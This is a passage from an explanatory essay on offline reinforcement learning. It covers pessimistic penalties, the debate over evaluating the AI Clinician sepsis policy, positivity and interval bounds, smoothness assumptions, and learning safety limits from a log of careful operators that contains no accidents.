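where π̂ is the behaviour policy as estimated from the log. TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others. If the log shows A 99% of the time and B 1%, a policy that splits evenly between them has moved 49 percentage points, so its TV is 0.49.

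If the penalty is strong enough, the program copies the log. No action in the log can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), the total from collecting the maximum reward of 1 forever, so moving all of a state's probability to a different action can gain at most that much. The penalty for doing so is α/(1 − γ)². Once α reaches 1 − γ, no departure from the log gains more than its penalty. With γ at 0.99, this happens at α = 0.01, so the program copies the log over nearly the whole range of α from 0 to 1.

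On the thousand-lever machine, with a single choice and γ at 0, a weak penalty doesn't help. If α is below 0.01, the program always pulls a lucky lever, because the gain in score from 0.99 to 1 outweighs the penalty. If α is higher, the program pulls the first lever about 91% of the time, as in the log, and other levers the remaining 9%. It then earns about 0.90 coins a pull, the same as an imitator. A program with the uncertainty penalty earns 0.99.

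More data from the same source doesn't close that gap. If the log were a million times as long, with the levers pulled in the same proportions, we could estimate precisely how bad the other 999 levers are. The uncertainty penalties would then shrink towards zero, but a strong enough closeness penalty would still hold the program to the logged mixture.

Imitation also suffers when a log mixes good and bad behaviour. If someone adds many random actions to a few expert demonstrations, an imitator starts to act randomly. A program with an uncertainty penalty can keep choosing what the expert did, because the random actions don't make the expert's results any less certain.

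Buckman and colleagues show that a closeness penalty is really an uncertainty penalty that treats every departure from the log as maximally uncertain. They conclude that a good measure of uncertainty is always better. The trouble is getting one. Counting works for levers and small grids, but a neural network generalises across states, so the count for any one state doesn't show how reliable its value is. They knew of no sound measure for neural networks in 2020. A closeness penalty needs only an estimate of what the behaviour policy does, which is easier to learn. (Developers use a penalty of this kind to keep language models close to an imitator of humans.)

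### A cap on departures

Both penalties can make a program overly cautious at every step, even though only a few decisions in a task may matter. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, 2023) proposes a limit B on the number of steps at which a policy may depart from the logged behaviour. Its example is a grid where the log contains two sets of routes. The shortest way to the goal starts along one route and crosses to another by a move that isn't in the log, so it needs only one departure.

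The budget b starts at B and drops by one whenever the policy departs. The program learns a value Q(s, b, a) for each action a in state s with b departures left. The value of the next state s′ is

V(s′, b) = max{ maxₐ Q(s′, b − 1, a), average of Q(s′, b, a) over the logged behaviour }

The program either takes the action that looks best, which uses one of its b remaining departures from the logged behaviour, or follows the log and keeps all b. When b is 0, it can only follow the log. Unlike a penalty during training, the cap on departures also applies strictly when the policy is in use, although the program usually has to estimate the logged behaviour.

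The method scored a total of 1,142 over 15 tasks in D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. The best earlier method with a complete set of results scored 1,070. Liu and colleagues claim the lead on the nine locomotion tasks, where the robots walk, hop or run, but their table gives 746 for their method and 789 for a rival called ARMOR. More surprisingly, with a budget of one departure in a task of up to 1,000 steps, their method still matched some well-known methods on those tasks. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks favour imitation.

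A cap on how often a policy departs doesn't limit the harm from each departure. Suppose the program plays the thousand-lever machine for 100 rounds and is allowed one departure. It may use that departure on a lucky lever, because it chooses departures by score and the lucky levers have the highest scores. The mistake costs about 0.9 coins. A single departure can be catastrophic if one of the levers breaks the machine. If the departure leads to a state that isn't in the log, the program has no recorded behaviour to go back to.

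### How the penalties have performed

Buckman and colleagues tested their theory on an eight-by-eight grid where moves sometimes went in a random direction. They compared imitation, an unpenalised program and both penalties, averaging results over 1,000 runs. One experiment used a log of 2,000 steps and varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal, and another varied the length of the log from one step to 200,000.

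The results fit the theory's predictions. The unpenalised program needed varied data and did badly when the behaviour policy nearly always made the same choices. Imitation was only as good as the behaviour policy. The closeness penalty did somewhat better than imitation. Unlike the uncertainty penalty, though, it didn't approach the best policy as the log grew.

They also ran neural networks on four MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari games, with 500,000 logged steps and only three runs per setting. They tested only the closeness penalty here, because they had no usable uncertainty measure. With the penalty, the program copied good players and improved a little on more exploratory ones. In Freeway, though, it barely beat imitation on some logs from which the unpenalised program learned to play almost perfectly.

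A comparison made five years after Buckman and colleagues' paper doesn't support their expectation that better uncertainty estimates would make closeness penalties obsolete. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated ten earlier algorithms on nine datasets, counting every trial in the real environment used to tune them. No algorithm did well everywhere. ReBRAC, which uses a closeness penalty, came top on five of the nine datasets at some level of tuning. IQL, which copies logged actions, giving more weight to those that seem to have worked well, did so on four.

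MOPO learns a simulator from the log and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the simulated rewards. Outside the locomotion tasks, MOPO and two other simulator-based methods never ranked above sixth and failed to beat plain imitation. These results aren't strong evidence against the 2020 theory, because MOPO measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, a technique Buckman and colleagues had already called poorly founded. The results do suggest that a crude penalty can be better than a refined one that depends on a bad estimate.

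### The improvements that pessimism gives up

The better the tested actions are, the less a pessimistic program can lose by avoiding untried ones. On the thousand-lever machine, the first lever pays one coin 99% of the time, so another lever that pays at most one coin could beat it by at most 0.01 coins a pull on average. If the only lever in the log paid 10% of the time, staying with it could lose up to 0.9 coins a pull.

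*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this objection with a two-lever game. One lever pays half the time, and the log contains no pulls of the other. A program with a large enough uncertainty penalty pulls the known lever for all 100 rounds. The paper's alternative trains on many guesses about how often the unknown lever pays, some above one half and some below, and aims for the best average result across them. It learns to try the unknown lever briefly and then stay with whichever lever is better.

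Ten trial pulls of a lever that pays 10% of the time would cost about four coins. If the unknown lever pays 90% of the time, never trying it costs 40 coins over the 100 rounds. This is a good argument against pessimism when mistakes do little harm. But the program learns about the lever by pulling it after training, so this is still trial and error, and it carries the same danger if the lever might permanently jam the machine.

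Ni and colleagues then tested the approach on 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks. They also added uncertainty penalties of different strengths to their own method, which makes the comparison fairly clean. These are the average scores, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100. The averages for the robot arm and the maze leave out datasets with zero scores.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
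| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot arm (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered scores on average, but penalties can help on individual tasks. On one log of a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best pessimistic methods still beat the unpenalised one on average in all four groups of tasks, including by 83.6 to 80.1 on D4RL locomotion and 64.9 to 28.8 on the full set of mazes. The unpenalised method was among the best on five of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, but on only three of the 15 with middling behaviour and narrow coverage.

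Even this method accounts for uncertainty, by stopping a simulated run when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. When Ni and colleagues made the runs stop earlier, the program had to rely more on its own estimates of later rewards. Those estimates became far too high, and the average D4RL locomotion score fell as low as 22.5. The researchers had used long simulated runs to control the overestimation that came back when they dropped the penalty.

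Ni and colleagues tuned their method by testing its policies in the true environment. They describe this as common practice, including for the methods they compared it with. Buckman and colleagues had objected that tuning α this way breaks the rules of offline learning, because each test is a new interaction with the environment. Such testing does no harm in a simulator, but a hospital that tried five penalty strengths on patients would be running the experiment that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

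### A choice without an estimate

A pessimistic program can give an untried lever a score of 0 without any evidence that the lever pays nothing. This penalty changes which lever the program picks, but the untried lever's payout still can't be determined from the logged data.

The program can still have a guarantee on how far its choice falls short of the best. On the thousand-lever machine, the analyst can conclude from the log, with 95% confidence, that the first lever pays at least 0.967 coins a pull on average. If the analyst also knows, from outside the log, that no lever can pay more than one coin a pull, then with the same confidence the first lever averages at most 0.033 coins a pull less than the best, whatever the untried levers pay.

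## Judging sepsis treatments that doctors rarely or never gave

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors disagree on how much of either to give, so similar patients often get different doses. This variation makes hospital records more useful to learn from. If every doctor gave similar patients the same doses, the records would contain the results of only one policy.

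In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used such records to train a system that recommends doses, and reported that its choices were better than the doctors'. Much of the later debate was about how to score a recommendation when the doctors had done something else.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

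The researchers had records of 17,083 admissions to five intensive-care units at a Boston teaching hospital, from a public database called MIMIC-III. They trained the system on 80% of these and held back the rest. They ran the final test on a separate database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* told the public that the system had analysed the records of 96,000 patients. That figure is the sum of the two databases, but the doses came from the 13,666 admissions in the training set.

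The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which served as the states. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 actions in total. The lowest level of each was a dose of zero, and the other four were quartiles of the doses that doctors had given. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days later and −100 if not.

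The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 state-action pairs. At about 14 steps per patient, the training set had roughly 197,000 steps, an average of between ten and eleven per pair. The doctors didn't spread their choices evenly, so many pairs had little data or none. The researchers therefore limited the system to actions that doctors took fairly often, and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times.

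This is a crude form of the pessimism in the previous section, since it removes a rare action instead of subtracting a penalty from its score. It stops the system from recommending treatments nobody tried, but chance can still strongly affect a survival rate based on five cases. If four out of five patients survive, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

The researchers built 500 versions of the system and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound. On the 128-hospital database, its policy had an estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the new policy. Mortality was lowest among the patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

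An estimate of 84.5 is suspiciously high. The researchers discounted rewards by 1% per step, so over a stay of 14 steps, even a policy that saved every patient would score only about 87. A true score of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died, but 16.4% of this population died in hospital. This calculation is rough, and shorter stays would raise the maximum score a little, but it suggests that the estimate relied on atypical patients.

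### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

The researchers scored the policy with the weighting method from the first section, which weights each recorded outcome by the ratio of the treatment's probability under the target policy to its probability under the doctors' practice. For a whole stay, the method multiplies the ratios from all the steps. If the target policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, the stay's weight drops to zero as soon as a doctor gives a different dose.

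Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by scoring a softened policy, which follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 actions. But patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation can still count for very little. Suppose doctors are equally likely to choose the recommended dose and one particular alternative. A patient who got the alternative at a single step then counts about 1/2,400 as much as a patient who got the recommended dose throughout.

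Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured the problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, five months before the AI Clinician paper came out. The co-authors included three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal. The group trained its own sepsis policy on MIMIC-III, with the same 25 actions and 750 states as the AI Clinician, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had received the recommended treatment at every step.

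Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for patients in general. Shorter stays are more likely to match a policy throughout because there are fewer steps at which the doctor and the policy can differ. If the two have an independent 70% chance of agreeing at each step, they have a 24% chance of agreeing throughout a four-step stay and a 1% chance of agreeing throughout a 13-step stay.

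With 25 patients, a death rate of around 21% (the rate in this group of patients) has a 95% margin of about 16 percentage points either way, so only a policy with a much higher or lower death rate would stand out. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six steps. To get 1,000 matching patients for the learned policy, the researchers would have needed about 154,000 test patients. More records would eventually solve this part of the problem, because the treatment sequences involved are rare rather than absent.

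### A policy of giving no drugs

When Gottesman and colleagues scored a policy of never giving either drug, one of their estimators ranked it above every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose care matched the no-drug policy were those who never needed treatment, and such patients tend to survive.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found the same pattern in the results of the AI Clinician paper, where giving no drugs scored higher than what the doctors did in most of the 500 models. Jeter and colleagues argued that the scoring was unfair to the doctors in difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts fully against the doctors but almost not at all against a policy that would have done something different, whether that would have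 saved the patient or killed them sooner.

More worryingly, the policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which could kill them. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the recorded outcomes of aggressive treatment look bad. There were no data on leaving them untreated, and the algorithm made the same mistake as the program with the untried levers by rating an option that doctors rarely or never chose as potentially better.

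The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's isn't strong evidence either. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and it was lowest where the gap was zero. They got the same U shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that gave no drugs, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so a large gap mostly identified a very sick patient.

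### The developers' reply

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system on 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both drugs. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. They objected to the four-hour steps too, because a patient's pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within that time. The averaged record might then make it look as if doctors had given the drug to someone with normal pressure.

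In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered that the rebuilt system used a different model and a small part of the original data, so its behaviour revealed little about their own system. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse, and researchers were still studying the choice of time step in 2025 (*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*). They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept that was not ready for use on patients and needed prospective testing.

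The system recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. The researchers therefore had a good answer to the claim that it was just exploiting healthy, untreated patients, because a system doing that would mostly recommend no drugs.

According to the reply, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had. The recommendations in those states may be supported, but they rest on little data.

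The developers also checked their model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulation predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. This suggests that the model describes what doctors do accurately, but it doesn't test what happens when somebody follows the AI Clinician, because the simulated doctors chose the same treatments as the real ones.

Komorowski and colleagues wrote that "little inference can be drawn" when the policy and the doctors differ, and there was little disagreement on this central point. But any benefit of the policy over the doctors has to come from those cases.

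Some of the critics were also developers, which may explain the agreement. In January 2019, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) offered advice on using patient records safely. It appeared in the journal that had published the AI Clinician, and Komorowski, Celi and Faisal were again among its authors.

### What software fills in when support is missing

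In causal inference, the condition that the AI Clinician came close to violating has the name *positivity*, or *overlap*. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, states it as follows. For every patient description x and action a,

if π(a | x) > 0, then π_β(a | x) > 0

where π is the target policy and π_β the behaviour policy. In words, doctors must sometimes give each kind of patient every treatment that the new policy might give them. Tamano notes that clinical guidelines can break this condition by ruling out a treatment for certain patients.

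Positivity is separate from another standard assumption, *unconfoundedness*, which requires the records to include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors give a drug only to patients who look strong, and nobody records how strong they look, the drug will seem better than it is, no matter how many patients receive it.

Suppose a policy would give 20% of patients a dose that doctors have never given to patients like them. The other 80% would get treatments that doctors already use, and 75% of them would survive, according to the log. Without further assumptions, an analyst can report only that overall survival would be between 60% and 80%, because the log has no data on how the new dose would affect the first group. The low figure assumes that everyone in that group dies, and the high figure assumes that everyone in it survives.

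If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the standard weighting method gives 60%. It averages over all patients, but the 20% contribute zero because none of them received the new dose, so each of them in effect counts as a death. If survival counts as +100 and death as −100, as in the AI Clinician study, the same method gives 40, which corresponds to 70% survival, because contributing zero now has the same effect as half of the 20% surviving. A common variant rescales the weights to add up to one and gives 75%, as though the new dose worked as well as the treatments the others received.

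The three answers come from the same records and differ only in the method's unstated assumption about the new dose. A longer log would make each answer more precise but would not bring them closer together.

Tamano proposes recovering support by using earlier readings. Suppose a guideline rules out a dose for patients whose blood pressure is normal. An analyst can group patients by their pressure four hours earlier. Among those whose pressure was low then, some still have low pressure and receive the dose, while others have recovered and don't. The dose has support within this group, though it has none among patients whose pressure is normal now.

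Tamano reports large gains over standard methods in experiments, especially when many individuals lack support. But the method also needs a model of survival whose error depends only on the earlier reading and the dose, not on the current reading. This assumption is weaker than requiring the whole model to be right, and researchers may find it easier to defend. They still can't confirm from the log that the error is the same for patients with normal pressure, because none of them received the dose.

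### Reporting an interval

The analyst can report the range of survival rates that the records allow instead of a single number. The 80% of patients who don't get the new dose contribute 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percentage points, to overall survival. If everyone who gets the new dose dies, overall survival is 60%, and if they all live, it is 80%.

These are *Manski bounds*, and they follow from the same reasoning as the earlier range of possible results for a treatment that only part of a population received. In general, if the policy gives an unsupported treatment to a share q of patients, and outcomes lie between ℓ and u, the interval is q × (u − ℓ) wide.

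If overall survival under current practice is 71%, the interval includes both better and worse results, so we can't tell from the records whether the new policy is an improvement. For every 1,000 patients, 200 would get the new dose, and anywhere from none to all of those 200 might die. A clinician who saw only a single estimate of 75% wouldn't know the range was this wide.

Intervals get wider when treatment has many steps, because each step adds another chance that the policy being evaluated will choose a treatment doctors never gave to patients in that state. Over a 13-step stay, a 1% chance at each step makes the interval for survival up to 12 percentage points wide, and a 5% chance makes it up to 49 points wide. This potential width is a good reason to report the interval, though it may also discourage people from doing so.

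Even when every treatment has support, we may only be able to estimate an interval for its effect. In *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, Huang and Jiang (2026) study outcomes such as disability, which are undefined for patients who die. They ask how a treatment affects patients who would survive with or without it. Nobody can identify these patients from the records, because the treated survivors also include people whom the treatment saved.

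Suppose 90% of patients survive with a treatment and 80% without it, and 70% of treated survivors recover well, so 63% of all treated patients survive and recover well. The treatment saves 10% of patients, and another 80% would survive either way. If everyone the treatment saves recovers well, the remaining 53 percentage points of good recoveries come from the 80% who would survive either way, so about 66% of that group recover well. If no one it saves recovers well, all 63 points come from that group, and about 79% of them recover well.

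Huang and Jiang then consider only policies with a survival rate at least as high as an existing policy's, and choose the one with the smallest worst-case regret relative to that policy. They apply this method to MIMIC-III, the Boston database used to train the AI Clinician. This is a sensible way to act on an interval, and is more careful about deaths than maximising a single score.

Huang and Jiang's method still requires overlap, because its formulas divide by the probability that a patient receives each treatment. They also assume that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, which rules out fatal side effects before anyone has looked at the data. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail for risky treatments.

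### Learning from similar patients

An interval of 20 points may be too wide to be useful, but doctors usually know something about similar patients. Suppose some slightly less sick patients received the new dose and 70% survived. A survival rate of 5% would then be odd among the sicker patients, who were almost the same.

*Lipschitz smoothness* turns that intuition into an inequality. Let μ(x) be the average outcome of the dose for patients with description x, and let d(x₁, x₂) be the distance between two descriptions. The outcome is smooth with constant L if

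|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂)

for all pairs of descriptions. A small L means that similar patients must have similar outcomes. The constant limits how fast the outcome can change, without requiring it to follow a straight line or any other particular shape.

If the patients who received the dose are at distance 0.1 from those who didn't, and L is 1, the two survival rates can differ by at most 10 points. Survival among the 20% is then between 60% and 80%, so these patients add between 12 and 16 points to the 60 from everyone else. The overall interval narrows from 60–80% to 72–76%, all of it above the 71% survival rate under current practice.

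Khan and colleagues use this assumption to bound the unsupported part of a policy's value. For each patient without support, they compute a lower and an upper bound from every supported patient, then keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. If another group at distance 0.3 had a survival rate of 95%, survival in the 20% would have to be at least 65%. The overall interval would then be 73–76%.

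Comparing unsupported patients with one another doesn't tighten the bounds, even though they must have similar outcomes too. A path from a supported patient through an unsupported one is never shorter than the direct path, so the direct comparison always gives a bound at least as tight. Khan and colleagues prove that, as a result, the worst-case number of operations grows with the square of the number of patients instead of its fifth power.

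To measure the distance between patients, someone has to decide whether ten years of age counts for as much as ten points of blood pressure. The data can't show which weighting is right for patients who never received the dose. Khan and colleagues say this choice should come from knowledge of the field.

Accuracy is also a problem when a description has many variables. According to their analysis, the typical error in the bounds can shrink as slowly as n to the power of −1/(d + 2), where n is the number of records and d the number of variables. With eight variables, halving the error can take about 1,000 times as much data. With the AI Clinician's 48 variables, it can take about 10¹⁵ times as much. These are worst cases, but they suggest that the method needs a short list of variables that matter. (Plaut and colleagues use a similar smoothness assumption about a mentor's advice.)

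### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues first tested their bounds on 1,299 records about yeast, each with eight measurements and one of four class labels. They treated naming a class as an action, with a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. The target policy chose classes with the probabilities from a fitted model. The behaviour policy used the same probabilities but set any below 5% to zero, so it never chose some classes that the target policy could choose.

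They drew samples of different sizes and counted how often the interval contained the target policy's true value, allowing an error of 0.01.

| Smoothness constant | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No smoothness assumed | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The constants 1 and 2 fail because the fitted outcomes change faster than they allow, even among supported actions. No interval is then possible, which Khan and colleagues count as a miss. So we can tell from a log that a constant is too small. The constants that did well here also restrict outcomes rather weakly. With L = 5, if two records differ by 0.2 in a single measurement, the average reward of one places no limit on that of the other, since the two could be 0 and 1.

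They also compared their intervals with those from an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, using simplified measurements and a constant of 1. Their intervals had an average width of 0.0031 with 1,000 records and 0.0017 with 3,000, compared with 0.0049 and 0.0024 for the earlier method. Both methods' intervals are very narrow partly because the target policy took each unsupported action less than 5% of the time. A medical policy that gives a fifth of its patients a new dose would depend much more on outcomes missing from the data.

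The second test used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page during one hour in May 2009. Yahoo had chosen the featured article at random, so every user had some chance of seeing every article, and the outcome was whether the user clicked. Khan and colleagues considered more selective policies, which show a random article to users above a cut-off on one measurement and only articles from a promising subset to everyone else. A log from such a policy has no data on the other articles for users below the cut-off, but someone might want to use it to evaluate a policy that shows those articles to them.

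Khan and colleagues report that their bounds in the two tests were valid, informative and tighter than bounds that don't assume smoothness. They could check this because the yeast labels give the reward for every action and Yahoo's random choices covered every article. A hospital has no data on how a dose would have affected patients who never received it.

### The cliff that a small constant rules out

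The example so far relies on similar patients who received the new dose. If nobody received it, comparing patients gives no information about its effect, and the analyst has to assume that outcomes change smoothly from one dose to another. Khan and colleagues distinguish their approach from work by Higbee and by Manski, which makes assumptions of this kind.

Suppose survival is 65% at one unit of a drug and 70% at two units, and a policy recommends four units. If survival can change by at most 5 points per unit, it must be between 60% and 80% at four units. Among 200 patients, this means between 40 and 80 deaths.

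Now suppose the drug becomes toxic above three units and only 10% survive at four. The true number of deaths is then 180, which is outside the interval because a limit of 5 points per unit rules out such a threshold. To allow for a fall to 10%, the analyst would need a limit of at least 30 points per unit. With that limit, survival at four units could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, which is only slightly narrower than the 0% to 100% range possible with no assumptions.

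If nobody has received more than two units, the analyst can't use the log to choose between the two limits, just as she couldn't use it to learn what lever C does. Nor can she use it to learn how a dose would affect kinds of patients who never received it. A dose that is safe for patients with working kidneys could be fatal just beyond the level of kidney damage where doctors stopped giving it, and they may well have stopped because they expected it to be fatal.

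At best, an analyst can show how the answer depends on the constant. Here is the range for the original example, where 70% of patients at distance 0.1 survived on the new dose.

| Smoothness constant | Survival on the new dose | Overall survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 74% |
| 1 | 60–80% | 72–76% |
| 2 | 50–90% | 70–78% |
| 3 | 40–100% | 68–80% |
| 5 | 20–100% | 64–80% |
| 7 or more | 0–100% | 60–80% |

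The lowest possible survival rate is 74% minus two points for each unit of L, so it stays at or above the current 71% only if L is at most 1.5. Doctors and pharmacologists can then debate whether survival could change faster than 15 points over a distance of 0.1. This is a much better question for them to debate than whether to trust the computer, because they may know how the drug works and where it becomes toxic.

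### Asking about a policy closer to the doctors'

Another option, which Gottesman and colleagues recommend, is to study only treatments that doctors have given and policies similar to the doctors' own. They write that "AI is not magic" and that nobody should expect to find a superb treatment that no clinician ever tried by applying it to the records. Researchers can still use it to find out which of the existing treatments worked best.

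In the example, the hospital could keep the new policy for the 80% and give the other 20% the best dose that doctors have already tried on such patients. If 62% of that group survive, overall survival would be 72.4%, up from the current 71%. The hospital can estimate this from its records, provided they include the reasons for the doctors' choices.

Evaluating small changes also makes better use of the data. Suppose doctors give a treatment 10% of the time at every step, and the new policy would give it 20% of the time. Every patient gets a positive weight, whatever the doctor did. Over 13 independent steps, the estimate from 3,855 patients is about as precise as one from 980 patients treated under the new policy. By comparison, only 25 patients matched the policy that recommended a single dose at every step.

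Gottesman and colleagues suggest policies that leave several treatments possible, partly because clinicians could then choose among the recommendations. A doctor who sees two reasonable doses can choose between them using information that the computer lacks.

The hospital could miss a better treatment by staying close to current practice. If the new dose would have saved 90% of the patients in the 20%, the policy that avoids it leads to 56 more deaths for every 1,000 patients treated, and the hospital could never learn this from its records. To find out how well the dose works, doctors would have to give it to some patients in a trial that could be stopped if it went badly.

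## Learning safety limits from a log without accidents

The sepsis records included thousands of deaths, so a program could learn which situations tended to end badly. A log from careful operators may contain no bad outcomes. Suppose a warehouse has 10,000 recorded steps of people driving a robot cart by remote control. The drivers never hit anything or went near the open edge of the loading dock. The warehouse now wants a program that moves goods faster than these drivers did, also without accidents.

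Researchers call this problem *offline safe reinforcement learning*. The log has two signals, a reward for doing the task well and a separate cost for doing something unsafe, and the program has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a limit. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give the standard form:

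maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ and D(π, π_β) ≤ ε

V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, and κ is the cost limit. D measures how far π departs from the behaviour policy, and ε is the largest departure allowed. If accidents only reduced the reward, a program could make up for an accident by working faster. With a separate cost limit of zero, no amount of reward makes an accident acceptable.

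### Fitting a cost model to zeros

To apply the limit, the program fits a model to the log to predict the cost of each action. Every recorded cost in the cart's log is zero, so a model that predicts zero for every action, including driving off the dock, fits perfectly. So does a model that predicts zero for the logged actions and one for all others. The limit allows any behaviour under the first model, but only what the drivers did under the second. As with lever C, we can't tell from held-back data which model is right.

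The same thing happens in more elaborate methods. Keswani and colleagues label a state −1 if it is safe and 25 if it violates the constraint, and train a network to predict the worst label that will follow each action. The training target for an action in state s that leads to state s′ is

(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max{ h(s), V(s′) }

where h(s) is the label of s, V(s′) is the predicted worst label from s′ onwards, and γ is the discount factor. Without violations, h(s) is always −1. If the network also predicts −1 everywhere, the target is −(1 − γ) − γ, or −1, so the prediction is exactly right and training has nothing to correct. The method pursues reward wherever the prediction is zero or below, which is now everywhere. Keswani and colleagues designed it for logs with both safe and unsafe runs, so this isn't a flaw in their results, but it does mean that the safety part can switch itself off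 without any warning.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) learns which states are safe by working backwards. A logged step counts as a positive example if it involves no violation and leads to a state already classed as safe. In a log without accidents, every example is positive, so a classifier can again classify every state as safe. The paper's theorem about recovering the truly safe region covers only areas where the logged behaviour has some minimum chance of staying inside, and assumes the classifier's errors are small.

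Other methods need fewer labels but still need some bad runs, which the warehouse doesn't have. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) works out a safety penalty for each step from a single label at the point where an unsafe run stopped. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses a small number of runs labelled as undesirable, along with many unlabelled ones.

### Ten thousand steps without an accident

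The cart's log does provide real evidence about the drivers. If each step had an independent chance p of an accident, the chance of 10,000 steps without one would be (1 − p) to the power of 10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so with 95% confidence the drivers' accident rate is below 0.03% a step. (A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.)

Even for the drivers, this limit is weaker than it sounds. If the accident rate were 0.03%, 95% of logs this long would contain at least one accident. To lower the limit to one in a million, the warehouse would need about three million accident-free steps. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. If the log consists of 100 trips and a wet floor makes a whole trip dangerous, the log is closer to 100 independent trials than to 10,000, and the limit is about 3% of trips.

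The limit also applies only to the mixture of actions that the drivers chose. Suppose they turned sharply on 100 of the 10,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Steps in the log | Highest accident rate at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving as the drivers did | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Turning sharply | 100 | 3% |
| Driving along the dock edge | 0 | 100% |

A program that drives along the edge on one step in a hundred could therefore have an accident rate of about 1% per step, more than 30 times the limit for the drivers. A longer log would lower the first two figures but not the third.

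### A rule written in words

The warehouse manager could give the program a written rule that going over the edge is an accident. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, a method built around this kind of rule.

Logs from careful operators can hide danger. When a robot heads for an obstacle, the operator steps in and ends the run. The last recorded state is still safe, with a cost of zero, but without the intervention the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A program that treats all zero-cost states alike may steer into such a state when no operator is there to stop it.

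PROCO first trains seven neural networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the five most accurate. A language model then writes a short program that labels any state as safe or unsafe. Its prompt contains a description of the robot's sensor readings, the safety rule in English, and an instruction to make the program a little stricter than the rule.

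In one task, a robot pushes a box past hazards and pillars. It breaks the safety rule if it comes within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touches a pillar. The language model's first program counted a state as unsafe if the robot was within 0.3 metres of a hazard or 0.45 metres of a pillar, and flagged 2% of the states in the safe log. Xue and colleagues wanted it to flag between 10% and 30%, so that states close to danger would count as dangerous. After feedback, the second program used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

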